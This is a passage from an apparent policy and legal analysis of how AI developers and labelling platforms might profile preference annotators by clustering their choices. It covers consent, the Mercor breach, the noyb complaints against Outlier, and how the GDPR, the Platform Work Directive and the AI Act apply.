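An attacker who steals a platform's records needs none of these methods to identify annotators. Mercor recruits specialists to train AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. Mercor told affected specialists in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information.

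Mercor (2026) reported in June that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The company did not say how many people were affected, but even 1 per cent would be nearly 50,000. It found no evidence that anyone had used the data fraudulently.

The lawsuits describe a much larger theft. Contractors who had trained AI models through Mercor filed the first of them on 1 April, as HR Dive reported. The law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* sets out the allegations in a later case, in which the firm represents the plaintiffs. The complaint puts the total at about four terabytes:

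- about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including CVs, contact details and Social Security numbers;
- about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, including recorded interviews and government identity documents;
- about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data.

The complaint also mentions screenshots from contractors' own devices. In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Mercor says it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits".

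Neither Mercor nor Hausfeld lists preference labels among the stolen data. Fortune mentioned what it called unconfirmed reports that the attackers might have obtained customers' datasets. Mercor says the effect on customers was very limited, partly because many of them run the work on their own platforms. If so, many of the specialists' names and choices were in different companies' files, and a thief would have needed both sets of files to match them.

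That separation protects annotators only while the two files share no identifiers. If the client's file uses the platform's worker IDs, someone who steals both files can match every choice to a name, however few choices each person made.

### Risks shown for annotators and risks inferred from other data

Two of these risks have affected people paid to label data or train AI. Worker IDs led to public profiles, and someone stole personal information from a platform. Both problems came from account data and did not require analysing anyone's choices.

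The evidence that writing can identify annotators comes from forum users and interviewed scientists. It probably applies to annotators who write their own prompts, especially specialists, though most of these annotators write much less. The evidence for membership inference comes from votes for Stack Exchange answers and from sorted film reviews. The mechanism should be the same for paid annotators' choices, but the amount of information leaked may differ.

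The evidence is weakest for identifying annotators from their picks alone. Most of it comes from film ratings, where people choose which films to rate and often rate the same ones in public. PRISM's creators could test this directly on the 530 people who took part in both of their studies. With those people's permission, they could hide the IDs and see how many of the later records they can match to the earlier ones, first using only the ratings, then adding the text. A match would only link two unnamed records, but the match rate would show how much protection annotators lose by working on more than one dataset.

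## Whether agreeing to annotate means agreeing to be profiled

An annotator who accepts a labelling task has agreed to judge answers, but it is less clear that they have also agreed to let a developer study them. Hired workers usually have a contract covering their tasks and pay. Research subjects normally find out beforehand what researchers want to learn about them, and they can refuse to take part. Researchers disagree about whether annotators are hired workers or research subjects.

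### Workers or research subjects

In the United States, the answer depends on the Common Rule, the federal regulations for research on people. These bind only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow them. Under the rule, a human subject is a living person "about whom" a researcher either obtains information through interaction and then uses or analyses it, or obtains or generates private information that can be traced to the person. Before starting such research, a researcher must submit it to an institutional review board, a committee that checks how the study treats its subjects.

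*Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* describes the disagreement. On one side, its authors, Kaushik, Lipton and London, place a 2021 paper by Shmueli and colleagues, which suggests that everyone who does online piecework for machine learning research is a human subject. Shmueli and colleagues noted that these workers' jobs vary so much that it is hard to separate data about the workers from data that merely come from them. Some review boards also take a broad view. Loyola University, for example, asks whether researchers will publish the data and whether they interact with people to collect them, but not whether the data are about those people.

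Kaushik and colleagues think this goes too far. Researchers with a small dataset often label it themselves, and nobody regards them as subjects of their own study. A worker who does the same task should likewise count as part of the research team. Otherwise everyone on a research team would be a human subject, since they all produce information that the team uses. On this view, a worker becomes a subject only when researchers analyse data about the worker. One clear case they give is a study in which people each wrote seven truths and seven lies, and the researchers examined how lying varied with age and gender.

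The same picks can yield information about answers or about the annotator, depending on the model the developer fits. When a developer trains an ordinary reward model, annotator 212's picks are information about answers, and Kaushik and colleagues would call 212 a worker. When the developer fits a mixture model to those picks, the result includes a 99.5 per cent probability that 212 belongs to group A, which is information about 212, even though 212 did nothing different.

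A developer could reply that the probability is only a by-product. Research teams also hold workers' payment details, and Kaushik and colleagues don't think this makes workers research subjects, because nobody studies those details to learn something general. The reply is somewhat convincing if the developer uses the groups to train a better model and then deletes the table. It fails if the developer publishes a finding that annotators fall into three types with different views on religion. It is also weak if the developer knows the annotators' names and estimates their traits, because that looks like generating private information about identifiable people.

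### The gap between collecting and analysing

The rules work least well when one team collects the data and another studies the people in it, as in a case Kaushik and colleagues describe. Williams and colleagues released a language dataset in 2018 with an anonymous code for each worker. Geva and colleagues later used this and similar datasets to test whether a model trained on some workers' writing could handle other workers' writing, and to train models to predict which worker had written a text. Williams's team had studied only the texts, and Geva's team never dealt with the workers or had their names, so it is doubtful that either needed a review, although a single team doing both jobs would have needed one.

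Anyone who clusters the annotators in a published preference dataset is in the second team's position. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the rule, so that a team would need approval before publishing data that others could use to ask questions about the workers, even if the data contained no names. Later studies of the anonymous data would still not count as research on human subjects unless they tried to re-identify someone. The board that approves the release would have to anticipate group inference, because no board would review it later.

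Much of this research would probably qualify for exempt status, a lighter procedure under the Common Rule. Researchers can't grant themselves this status, and the exemption that best fits annotation requires subjects to agree in advance to the collection of information. A review board would have to decide whether agreeing to compare chatbot answers meets that requirement.

Few published AI papers report ethical review or consent from the people who supplied their data. Shmueli and colleagues counted 703 papers that used crowdworkers at the leading language-technology venues between 2015 and 2020, and only 14 (2 per cent) mentioned an ethical review or an exemption. Kevin McKee later examined papers from two general AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, that had collected new data from people, and fewer than a quarter gave details of ethical review, consent or payment. Will Hawkins and Brent Mittelstadt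 found in 2023 that psychology papers disclosed these details much more often than AI papers that relied on the same kind of workers. These studies counted only what was reported, so some teams may have obtained a review or consent without mentioning it.

The debate about the Common Rule changes little for most paid annotators, because a company that trains a product with its own money usually falls outside the regulations, whatever it infers about them. Kaushik and colleagues accept that workers who aren't research subjects can still face risks to their privacy and autonomy, and look to labour rules for protection.

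### What the annotator's job implies for profiling

Developers can also ask what role they want annotators to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three: annotators can extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence, or exercise authority. The paper doesn't discuss profiling, but its distinctions are relevant because developers have different reasons to learn about annotators in each role.

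In the first role, annotators apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked largely this way in 2022, and one of its criteria for choosing annotators was agreement with its researchers on at least 75 per cent of test items. Such a developer needs to know how often each annotator disagrees with the designers. One score per person is enough, so the developer has no good reason to sort annotators by outlook. The score can still do harm, because annotators whose religious views differ from the designers' may lose work over those differences even if nobody has inferred their religion.

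Annotators who supply evidence help the developer find something out. If the question is factual, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, the developer needs to know who has the relevant expertise, and can learn this better by asking about qualifications than by clustering people's choices. If the question is whether a text would harm a community, its members may notice harms that others miss, as the Chicago residents did when they labelled tweets alongside students. This is a reason to give their labels more weight, but again the developer can ask people about their experience. Group inference is most useful for learning how opinions are distributed in a population, and even then the developer doesn't need to keep a record of who was in each group.

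In the third role, annotators settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, much as a small legislature would. Their choices count because they represent the public. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* allows that a developer might weight these choices by group. It cites "jury learning", a 2022 system that models each annotator and lets the developer choose the groups on the jury and their proportions.

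This is the strongest case for using groups, but it does little to justify inferring them in secret. Members of a legislature know whom they represent and how their votes count. An annotator whom a model has silently assigned to a constituency knows neither. It is less clear whether the developer should keep a record of each person's choices. Legislators usually vote in public so that constituents can hold them to account, while secrecy protects jurors and ordinary voters from pressure. Annotators have no constituents to answer to, and they depend on the companies that see their choices, so secrecy seems better for them.

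Many annotators can't tell whether they are supposed to apply company policy, the public's standards or their own views. InstructGPT's instructions told its annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean any of the three. Someone who thinks they are applying company policy hasn't agreed to reveal their own values. An analyst who reads their choices as personal opinions may also misjudge them.

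### What annotators agree to at present

Prolific, which recruited PRISM's participants, openly asks them about sensitive traits, which can include race, ethnic origin, politics, religion, health and sexual orientation. It tells participants that it processes these answers only with their consent, which they can withdraw at any time by deleting the answers, according to Prolific's *Data protection and privacy/GDPR*. Researchers receive basic demographic information, answers to any screening questions they used, and the participant's history on the platform. Prolific attaches this information to an ID instead of a name, but reminds researchers in *Participants' personal data* that it is still personal data.

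These controls apply to what participants state about themselves. Suppose a participant deletes the answer "Muslim" from their profile. Any researcher who has already received it is separately responsible for that copy, so the participant may have to contact each one. Deleting the answer also leaves the participant's choices in a preference study unchanged, even if those choices suggest the same religion.

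TELUS Digital, a large vendor that hires raters and translators as contractors, works in a similar way. Its privacy notice (TELUS Digital, 2026) lists gender, age, ethnicity, skin tone, health data and eye shape as information that contractors can volunteer and later remove. The company promises to ask for explicit consent when a particular study needs sensitive data. But it keeps personal data that someone supplies for a study until the study ends, even if the person withdraws earlier. The notice doesn't make clear whether those data include ordinary ratings, and it doesn't cover traits that TELUS Digital or a customer might infer from ratings.

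Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers workers on Outlier and Remotasks, comes closer to mentioning such inference. It states that the company uses workers' information to "assess and understand your preferences". Its example, suggesting tasks that a worker might like, is harmless. But the information listed for this purpose includes the worker's activity, and Scale elsewhere reserves the right to use such information to improve its own and its customers' products. A lawyer could argue that these two purposes together cover sorting annotators by outlook, though hardly any worker would guess this from reading them. Scale doesn't ask for consent to either use. It relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company process data without permission if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person.

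### The complaints against Outlier

A dispute in Europe now involves the difference between disclosing a practice and getting consent to it. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers, who write prompts and rank answers for customers such as Meta, OpenAI and Google.

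The complaints make three main allegations:

- Outlier's website sends data about workers to outside companies while they work. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, names TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook among the trackers' owners. The French complaint alleges that another tool, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports.
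- Workers must repeatedly prove who they are with identity documents and video of their faces.
- Four workers asked for a copy of their personal data and got no answer.

None of the complaints, as reported, concerns inferred groups, but a worker who can't obtain their own data can't check whether a company has put them in one. The tracking might also make it easier to infer groups. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) cites researchers who said the activity records could be turned into a replay of a work session. Such a replay could show how long someone hesitated between two answers, and so how strongly they felt.

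Scale rejected the allegations the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them, and that it uses the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people correctly. It also said that it doesn't sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models. Customers do train models on the labels, so Scale presumably doesn't count labels as personal data, though an annotator whose labels reveal their religion might disagree.

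Scale's own documents complicate its claim about consent. On some projects, a separate tool takes a screenshot about once a minute. Workers switch it on themselves, but Scale states in its August 2026 notice that its legal basis for this monitoring is legitimate interests, not GDPR consent. Workers who refuse can stay on Outlier and do other projects, but they can't do paid work on the monitored ones. Those who switch the tool on have agreed to the monitoring in the ordinary sense, though Scale doesn't treat this as legal consent. The notice covers only this tool, so it doesn't show what the website's trackers collect or on what legal ground.

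No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Popular AI reported on them in early November 2026.

### Why consent is a weak safeguard

Even if companies asked annotators for permission to profile them, many couldn't afford to refuse. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker in India who said they spent three days comparing pairs of AI answers, for five hours a day. The worker earned between $20 and $30, then received an email about an unspecified breach of policy, lost the account and was never paid. This is one person's account, but annotators who have heard such stories may well hesitate to decline a request from the platform. Larger organisations also struggle with platforms' terms. The University of Washington's *Prolific user agreement* warns its engineers that Prolific has neither accepted the university's standard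 terms nor signed a privacy agreement with it.

Profiling is easier to make optional than screen monitoring. If an annotator refuses to be profiled, the developer can remove the annotator ID from that person's choices and still use them to train an ordinary reward model. The choices are just as useful for that purpose, so there is no reason to pay less for them.

Giving annotators a real choice about profiling can skew the data, however, because the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 annotators belong to a minority with reason to fear profiling. If half of them refuse and only a tenth of the others do, the minority's share of the linked data falls from 10 to under 6 per cent. A developer who wanted to identify groups in order to serve that minority would then know less about it.

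The second difficulty is that developers often don't know how they will later want to use the data. Kaushik and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers tend to collect data first and form many of their questions afterwards. An annotator who signed up in 2022 could not have agreed to a clustering method invented in 2025. A very broad consent form would cover it, but people who agree to any future use can't weigh the risks of a particular one.

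Asking annotators again is better. The PRISM researchers did so for their follow-up study, and about a third of the original participants took part. Those who don't reply have not agreed, so the developer would have to leave them out. Asking again is also possible only if the developer has kept a link between each record and its annotator.

### Withdrawing after the model is trained

An annotator who changes their mind can ask the developer to delete their choices, their latent vector and their group assignment. Deleting the vector alone isn't enough, since the encoder can recompute it from the choices. If the dataset has been published, the developer can't recall the copies.

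The trained model is harder to correct, because one person's choices have affected its scores for everybody. In the earlier example with three annotators, group A's estimated share falls from 40 per cent to 10 per cent if annotator 212 withdraws and the developer repeats the calculation. With thousands of annotators, one withdrawal would hardly change the result, and retraining a large model to account for it would be expensive.

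Whether deleting data is enough depends on why the annotator is withdrawing. Deleting their choices and everything computed from those choices largely satisfies an annotator who doesn't want the company to hold a profile of them. But if they object to having helped build the product, only retraining the model without their data would satisfy them. A developer can reasonably promise to delete the records promptly and leave them out of the next training run, as long as it admits that the current model will stay as it is.

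### When other people's disclosures reveal a trait

The hardest problem for consent is that an analyst can estimate a person's trait from what other people disclosed. Suppose annotator 212 belongs to an inferred group of 300 and chose "Prefer not to say" when asked about religion. Sixty members of the group did answer, and 54 of them said they were Muslim. The analyst has grounds to estimate a 90 per cent probability that annotator 212 is Muslim, and can do the same for the other 239 members who did not disclose their religion.

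Annotator 212 can't prevent this by staying silent, and the volunteers can't do much about it either. If one of the 54 withdraws, the estimate falls from 90 to 89.8 per cent. Each volunteer agreed to disclose a fact about themselves and probably didn't think of it as disclosing something about 240 strangers.

The estimate may also be wrong, because people who volunteer an answer aren't typical. If Muslims in this group were twice as likely as the others to answer the question, only about 80 per cent of the members who didn't answer would be Muslim. The analyst would expect to mislabel 24 people but would mislabel about 48, and they wouldn't know there was a record to correct.

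One could object that all statistical research applies its findings to people who never took part. Medical researchers learn from volunteers that smoking causes cancer, and nobody thinks they need permission from the other smokers the finding applies to. This is a good argument against forbidding the general finding that one group of annotators is mostly Muslim.

But to say anything about 212, the analyst must also apply the finding to 212's own record. That step uses choices that 212 supplied for another purpose, and a developer can ask permission to take it or not take it. Consent can therefore offer some protection if it covers how a person's choices are used as well as which questions they answer. That protection ends once a developer tells others who is in which group and what the group has in common, because anyone can then infer the shared trait for each member.

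Individual permission should therefore be combined with a collective rule. A developer could commit to never attaching estimated traits to individual annotators, even those who have agreed to it. Annotators' representatives could also negotiate the terms for everyone, since one annotator's refusal has almost no effect.

### What an adequate notice would contain

A developer who wants to infer groups should tell annotators before they accept the work, separately from the general privacy policy, and in few enough words to fit on one screen. For a project that asks people for their own preferences, the notice might read:

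> We will use your choices to train a model that scores chatbot answers. We want you to pick the answer you prefer yourself, even if you think we would prefer the other one. We would also like to link all your choices with a code and use them to sort annotators into groups with similar preferences, which helps us check whether our model serves some people badly. Your choices may give clues to your religion, politics, health or other private matters. We will not estimate these things about you, even if other people in your group have told us about themselves. Three members of our research team can see your group, but your project manager, our customers and the platform that pays you cannot. We will not use your group to decide what work you get, what we pay you or whether you keep your account. You can say no and still get the same tasks and pay, and we will remove the code from your choices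 before we train on them. If you say yes, you can change your mind until we delete the codes on 30 June. If you do, we will delete your choices within 30 days and leave them out of future training, but we cannot remove their effect from models we have already trained. We will not publish your choices with the code, and we will ask you again before we use them for anything else.

The notice would need to name a contact outside the team that assigns the work, so that annotators can complain without risking their income. The platform would also have to agree to the notice, because a developer can't promise that the platform won't run its own analysis on the same choices. An annotator's agreement would not permit uses that the law forbids even with consent.

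Some developers couldn't honestly send this notice. A company that drops annotators for disagreeing with its designers can't tell them to follow their own preferences and promise that their outlook won't affect their work. It would have to describe that practice instead, and fewer people might agree to be profiled. Annotators can't easily check the other promises either, but an outside auditor could test the promise of equal treatment by comparing the tasks and pay of people who agreed and people who refused.

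## What data protection and platform work law allows

An annotator's consent to profiling may not make it lawful. EU lawmakers assume that people who depend on an online platform for income can't freely refuse its requests, and they bar platforms from making some inferences about workers even if the workers consent.

Suppose a labelling platform fits a mixture model to the choices of its 900 annotators in the EU, which puts them into three groups of 300. Nobody intended to sort them by religion, but an engineer later compares the groups with the profiles that some annotators filled in and finds the same pattern as in the earlier example. In group C, 54 of the 60 people who stated a religion are Muslim. The group's other 240 members didn't state one.

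What the platform can do next depends on the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find paid tasks through apps and websites.

### Whether choices and vectors are personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which it defines as information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads this definition broadly, so a record that annotator 212 picked the blunt answer may be information about the annotator as well as the answer.

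In Nowak (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his marked script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. It noted that the comments were also information about the examiner. An annotator who judges a chatbot's answers is in much the same position as the examiner.

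In EDPS v SRB (2025), the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court ruled that personal opinions necessarily relate to individuals, but that coded data aren't always personal data for the recipient, as Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but it also matters for companies because that regulation and the GDPR define personal data identically, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out.

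The platform knows who annotator 212 is, so 212's choices are personal data when the platform holds them. Scale AI's reply to noyb's complaints is therefore hard to reconcile with the judgment, unless labels stop being personal data when a customer receives them without names. A customer could fairly argue that they do if it had no realistic way to identify 212, but the argument would be much weaker if 212's prompts mentioned an employer and a home town.

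The platform must tell annotators who will receive their labels even if the customer can't identify anyone. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court assessed this duty from the viewpoint of the organisation that collects the data, at the time of collection.

Latent vectors and group labels are personal data if the platform stores them under a code it can trace to an annotator, even though the annotator didn't supply them. An annotator can therefore ask for a copy of their group assignment as well as their choices. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, and gives the prediction of "personal preferences" as an example. The platform also needs a legal ground for assigning annotators to groups. Legitimate interest might be enough for sorting them by their taste for blunt answers, if the platform told them and the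 effect on them was small, but it isn't enough for sensitive data.

### When a group label reveals religion

The GDPR forbids companies from processing special-category data unless one of a few exceptions applies. These data include anything that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

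A label such as "group C" may fall under the ban even though it doesn't mention religion. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian rule that made the heads of publicly funded bodies declare their interests online, including their partner's name. Readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* reports that the Court concluded that data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" are special-category data.

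In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court held that the ban applies whether or not a company is trying to learn something sensitive, and whether or not the information is correct. In Lindenapotheke (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else.

After these rulings, the platform can't defend itself by saying it only wanted a better reward model. It now has good grounds to guess that any member of group C who hasn't disclosed their religion is Muslim, so the group label has very probably become special-category data.

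It is less clear whether the label counted as sensitive data before the engineer looked. The platform already had the profiles and the choices, and only had to combine them. But in the Lithuanian case a reader needed only a name to infer the trait, while here the inference took a mixture model and 60 other people's answers. If every record from which a skilled analyst could infer a trait were sensitive, the strict rules would cover nearly everything a company knows about its workers. The Court hasn't settled how much effort an inference can take, or how probable it must be, for the data to count as sensitive. A label that predicts religion only weakly probably wouldn't count.

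This uncertainty gives platforms a reason not to check what their groups have in common, although an audit may require exactly that check.

### Whether the trained model is anonymous

If the platform deletes the group assignments, it still has the reward models it trained with them. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, set out a test for whether such models are anonymous. A model trained on personal data passes only if the chance of extracting anyone's data from it directly and the chance of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators decide case by case, and consider all the means of getting the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

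EM's table of probabilities fails this test, because its purpose is to show which group each annotator belongs to. Latent vectors stored under annotator IDs fail for the same reason. Group C's reward model could pass, because it combines 300 people's choices and even a successful membership inference attack wouldn't show whose preference was in the data. A chatbot would be harder to call anonymous if annotators wrote their own prompts and the developer trained it by direct preference optimisation, which in Feng and colleagues' tests leaked more than the alternative.

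The Board also said that the GDPR doesn't apply to the later use of an unlawfully trained model if the model is truly anonymous. The platform might therefore keep using group C's reward model even after being fined for how it trained the model, although regulators can also order a company to erase such a model.

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed so far

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part on AI became law in July 2026, but the part that would amend the GDPR has not.

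The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Its position would also make personal data more available for AI training, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

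The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reports that the responsible commissioner hoped for one in the first quarter of 2027, while a parliamentary adviser expected the talks to take longer. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions in its largest party group. The Court's rulings on personal and sensitive data therefore still apply.

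### Inferences that platforms may not make

The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) adds stricter rules for platforms. It covers work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it excludes annotators who work in Kenya or India. Its data rules protect contractors as well as employees. The directive very probably covers data labelling, because its preamble mentions microwork platforms, which split work such as tagging into small online tasks.

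Article 7(1)(e) forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data to infer any of the following:

- racial or ethnic origin, or migration status;
- political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs;
- disability, health, or emotional or psychological state;
- trade union membership;
- sex life or sexual orientation.

Sex and age aren't on the list, so a platform that used annotators' choices to guess who was a woman or over 60 wouldn't break this rule, though the GDPR and equality law would still apply. Emotional state is on the list, so a platform couldn't use monitoring software to estimate annotators' moods and discount the labels they gave in a bad mood.

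The ban has no exception for consent. The preamble adds that platforms shouldn't rely on consent at all to process workers' personal data. A preamble isn't binding, but courts use it to interpret the articles. Even if asking annotators to opt in to profiling is still the decent thing to do, a platform would therefore need a legal ground other than their consent.

### Whether a reward model falls under the ban

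The Directive defines a monitoring system as one that a platform uses to monitor, supervise or evaluate people's work, or to support those tasks. A decision-making system takes or supports decisions that significantly affect the people doing the work. Article 7(3) extends the bans to automated systems that take or support decisions affecting people "in any manner", even if the effect isn't significant.

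A lawyer for the platform would argue that a reward model scores answers, not people, and that if nobody uses the groups to assign work, no decision about an annotator depends on them, so even Article 7(3) doesn't apply. The lawyer would add that Article 7 forbids processing data "to infer" a trait, which implies a purpose, and that the platform's purpose was to predict which answers annotators would pick.

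A lawyer for the annotators would reply that making these picks is the work they do. A model that measures how well each person's picks fit a pattern can also be used to evaluate that person, and developers do remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers. Some systems, such as the one Poddar and colleagues built, choose each person's next comparisons to learn that person's vector faster, which on a platform would be a decision about that person's tasks. As for purpose, the Court has already held under the GDPR that intention doesn't matter.

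The platform has the better argument if the model only trains a chatbot. It may also be right about purpose, because the GDPR covers data "revealing" a trait, which describes an effect, while the platform work law's "to infer" more naturally describes an aim. But a platform that keeps using the groups after learning about group C's religion can't claim ignorance, and if it marks the other 240 members as probably Muslim, it is plainly aiming to infer their religion. The Court hasn't yet interpreted the article.

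### When groups affect tasks or pay

If the platform uses the groups to assign tasks or set pay, it clearly has an automated decision-making system, because the Directive's definition includes decisions about access to assignments and the pricing of individual tasks. The platform could still argue that it isn't using the system to infer religion. Even if that argument succeeded, the platform would have to justify any rule that mainly disadvantages Muslims, because EU equality law also forbids indirect discrimination.

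Such a system also brings several duties:

- Under Article 8, the platform must assess the risks to people's data, ask the annotators and their representatives for their views, and give the assessment to workers' representatives.
- Under Article 9, it must tell annotators in writing, by their first working day, that the system exists, which kinds of decision it supports, which main parameters it uses and how much each one counts.
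- Under Articles 10 and 11, a person must take any decision to suspend or close an account, and annotators can ask for an explanation and a review. Article 11 doesn't cover people who count as business users under another EU law.

Articles 8 and 9 also cover monitoring systems, so they apply to software that evaluates annotators' work even if it never sets anyone's pay. Article 9 is particularly hard to satisfy when a platform uses latent vectors. The platform could truthfully write that a list of unlabelled numbers, computed from past choices, determines who sees which tasks, but annotators would hardly find that explanation intelligible.

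Data protection authorities enforce the data rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A platform with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €40 million.

### Where annotators can rely on the Directive

The GDPR applies directly throughout the EU, but member states have to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). They were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About half of the countries without a law were debating one just before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

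In the other 23 countries, annotators generally can't sue a private platform for breaking the Directive until a national law implements it, although courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can. Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints about Outlier, only Italy met the deadline.

### What the AI Act allows for detecting bias

Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, gives companies limited permission to use sensitive data. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it as a legal basis for detecting bias with special-category data. The article took effect on 27 July 2026. Before then, only providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, had this permission under the Act. Article 4a extends it to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The same amendments postponed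 the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. In addition, the company must:

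- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't do;
- limit re-use of the data, replace names with codes and apply state-of-the-art security;
- restrict access to authorised people and document it;
- keep the data from all other parties;
- delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed them.

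Most steps of an audit need only annotator IDs, so the first condition rules out using religious data in them. It does not rule out using that data to test whether the people in a badly served group share a religion.

The platform holds the religious profiles, but a customer often holds the reward model, and Article 4a bars either from sending the sensitive data to the other. Having an outside custodian compare traits with groups may not work either, unless the custodian counts as part of the company's own operation. The deletion rule also prevents the company from keeping the same profiles to test the next model.

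It is also unclear whether the permission in Article 4a covers a model that never leaves the company. The AI Act mostly doesn't apply to research and development before release, so a strict reader could conclude that the permission doesn't apply then either. That would defeat much of its purpose, since the best time to correct a biased model is before release.

Article 4a probably doesn't override the Directive. The AI Act leaves room for laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and Article 4a, which permits companies to process sensitive data, doesn't mention inferences about individuals. A platform can comply with both laws by comparing the groups with answers that annotators volunteered, reporting only totals, and never estimating the religion of anyone who didn't answer.

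### What the platform can do with its three groups

| Use of the groups | Likely position in EU law |
|---|---|
| Train a reward model for each group, then delete the assignments | Lawful with notice and a legal ground, but doubtful once the platform knows about group C's religion |
| Compare the groups with volunteered religion, in totals only | Lawful if the platform meets every condition of Article 4a |
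| Mark the other 240 members of group C as probably Muslim | Unlawful under the GDPR unless an exception applies, and under the Directive if the mark supports any decision about them |
| Assign tasks or set pay by group | Very risky once the platform knows about group C's religion, even if it never records anyone's religion |

The law therefore favours suppressing individual group labels, with a narrow exception for audits. The platform's safest course is to finish any audit that Article 4a allows and then delete the group assignments. The platform must tell annotators about any monitoring or decision-making system, but this duty doesn't entitle anyone else to learn who is in group C.

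An AI developer that buys labels from the platform has more freedom. It usually isn't a platform, so the Directive doesn't apply to groups it infers for its own purposes. If the labels arrive under codes it can't trace to individual annotators, the GDPR may not apply either. The same clustering could then be lawful for the developer but unlawful for the platform, although the developer would probably know less about what the groups have in common.

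### The same platform in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by religion, but it doesn't forbid them to infer a worker's religion. It also doesn't protect independent contractors, as many annotators are. Section 1981, an older civil rights law, does protect contractors, but only against racial discrimination.

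California offers the most protection. Its Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered workers and contractors since 2023, and it counts inferences about a person's preferences or attitudes as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile. An annotator there could ask a large platform for their group assignment. People can limit how a company uses sensitive data, including data about religion, but only when the company is trying to infer something about them. The platform that discovered group C's religion by accident would therefore have a much better defence in California than in the EU.

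Further California rules, due to apply from January 2027, cover automated systems that replace human judgment in decisions about hiring or pay, including for contractors. Companies will have to give notice and explain how the system reached a decision. Privacy laws in most other states exclude people acting as workers, so an annotator there would have to show that the platform used the group label to discriminate unlawfully.

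## What goes wrong when group labels are put to use

EU law limits a platform's freedom to assign work by group, but annotators can lose work for holding a minority view even if nobody has sorted them into groups. Many projects score annotators by how often they agree with each other or with an answer key, and drop those who score low. An annotator who disagrees for a reason can score as low as one who isn't reading the items.

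### How a quality score turns dissent into error

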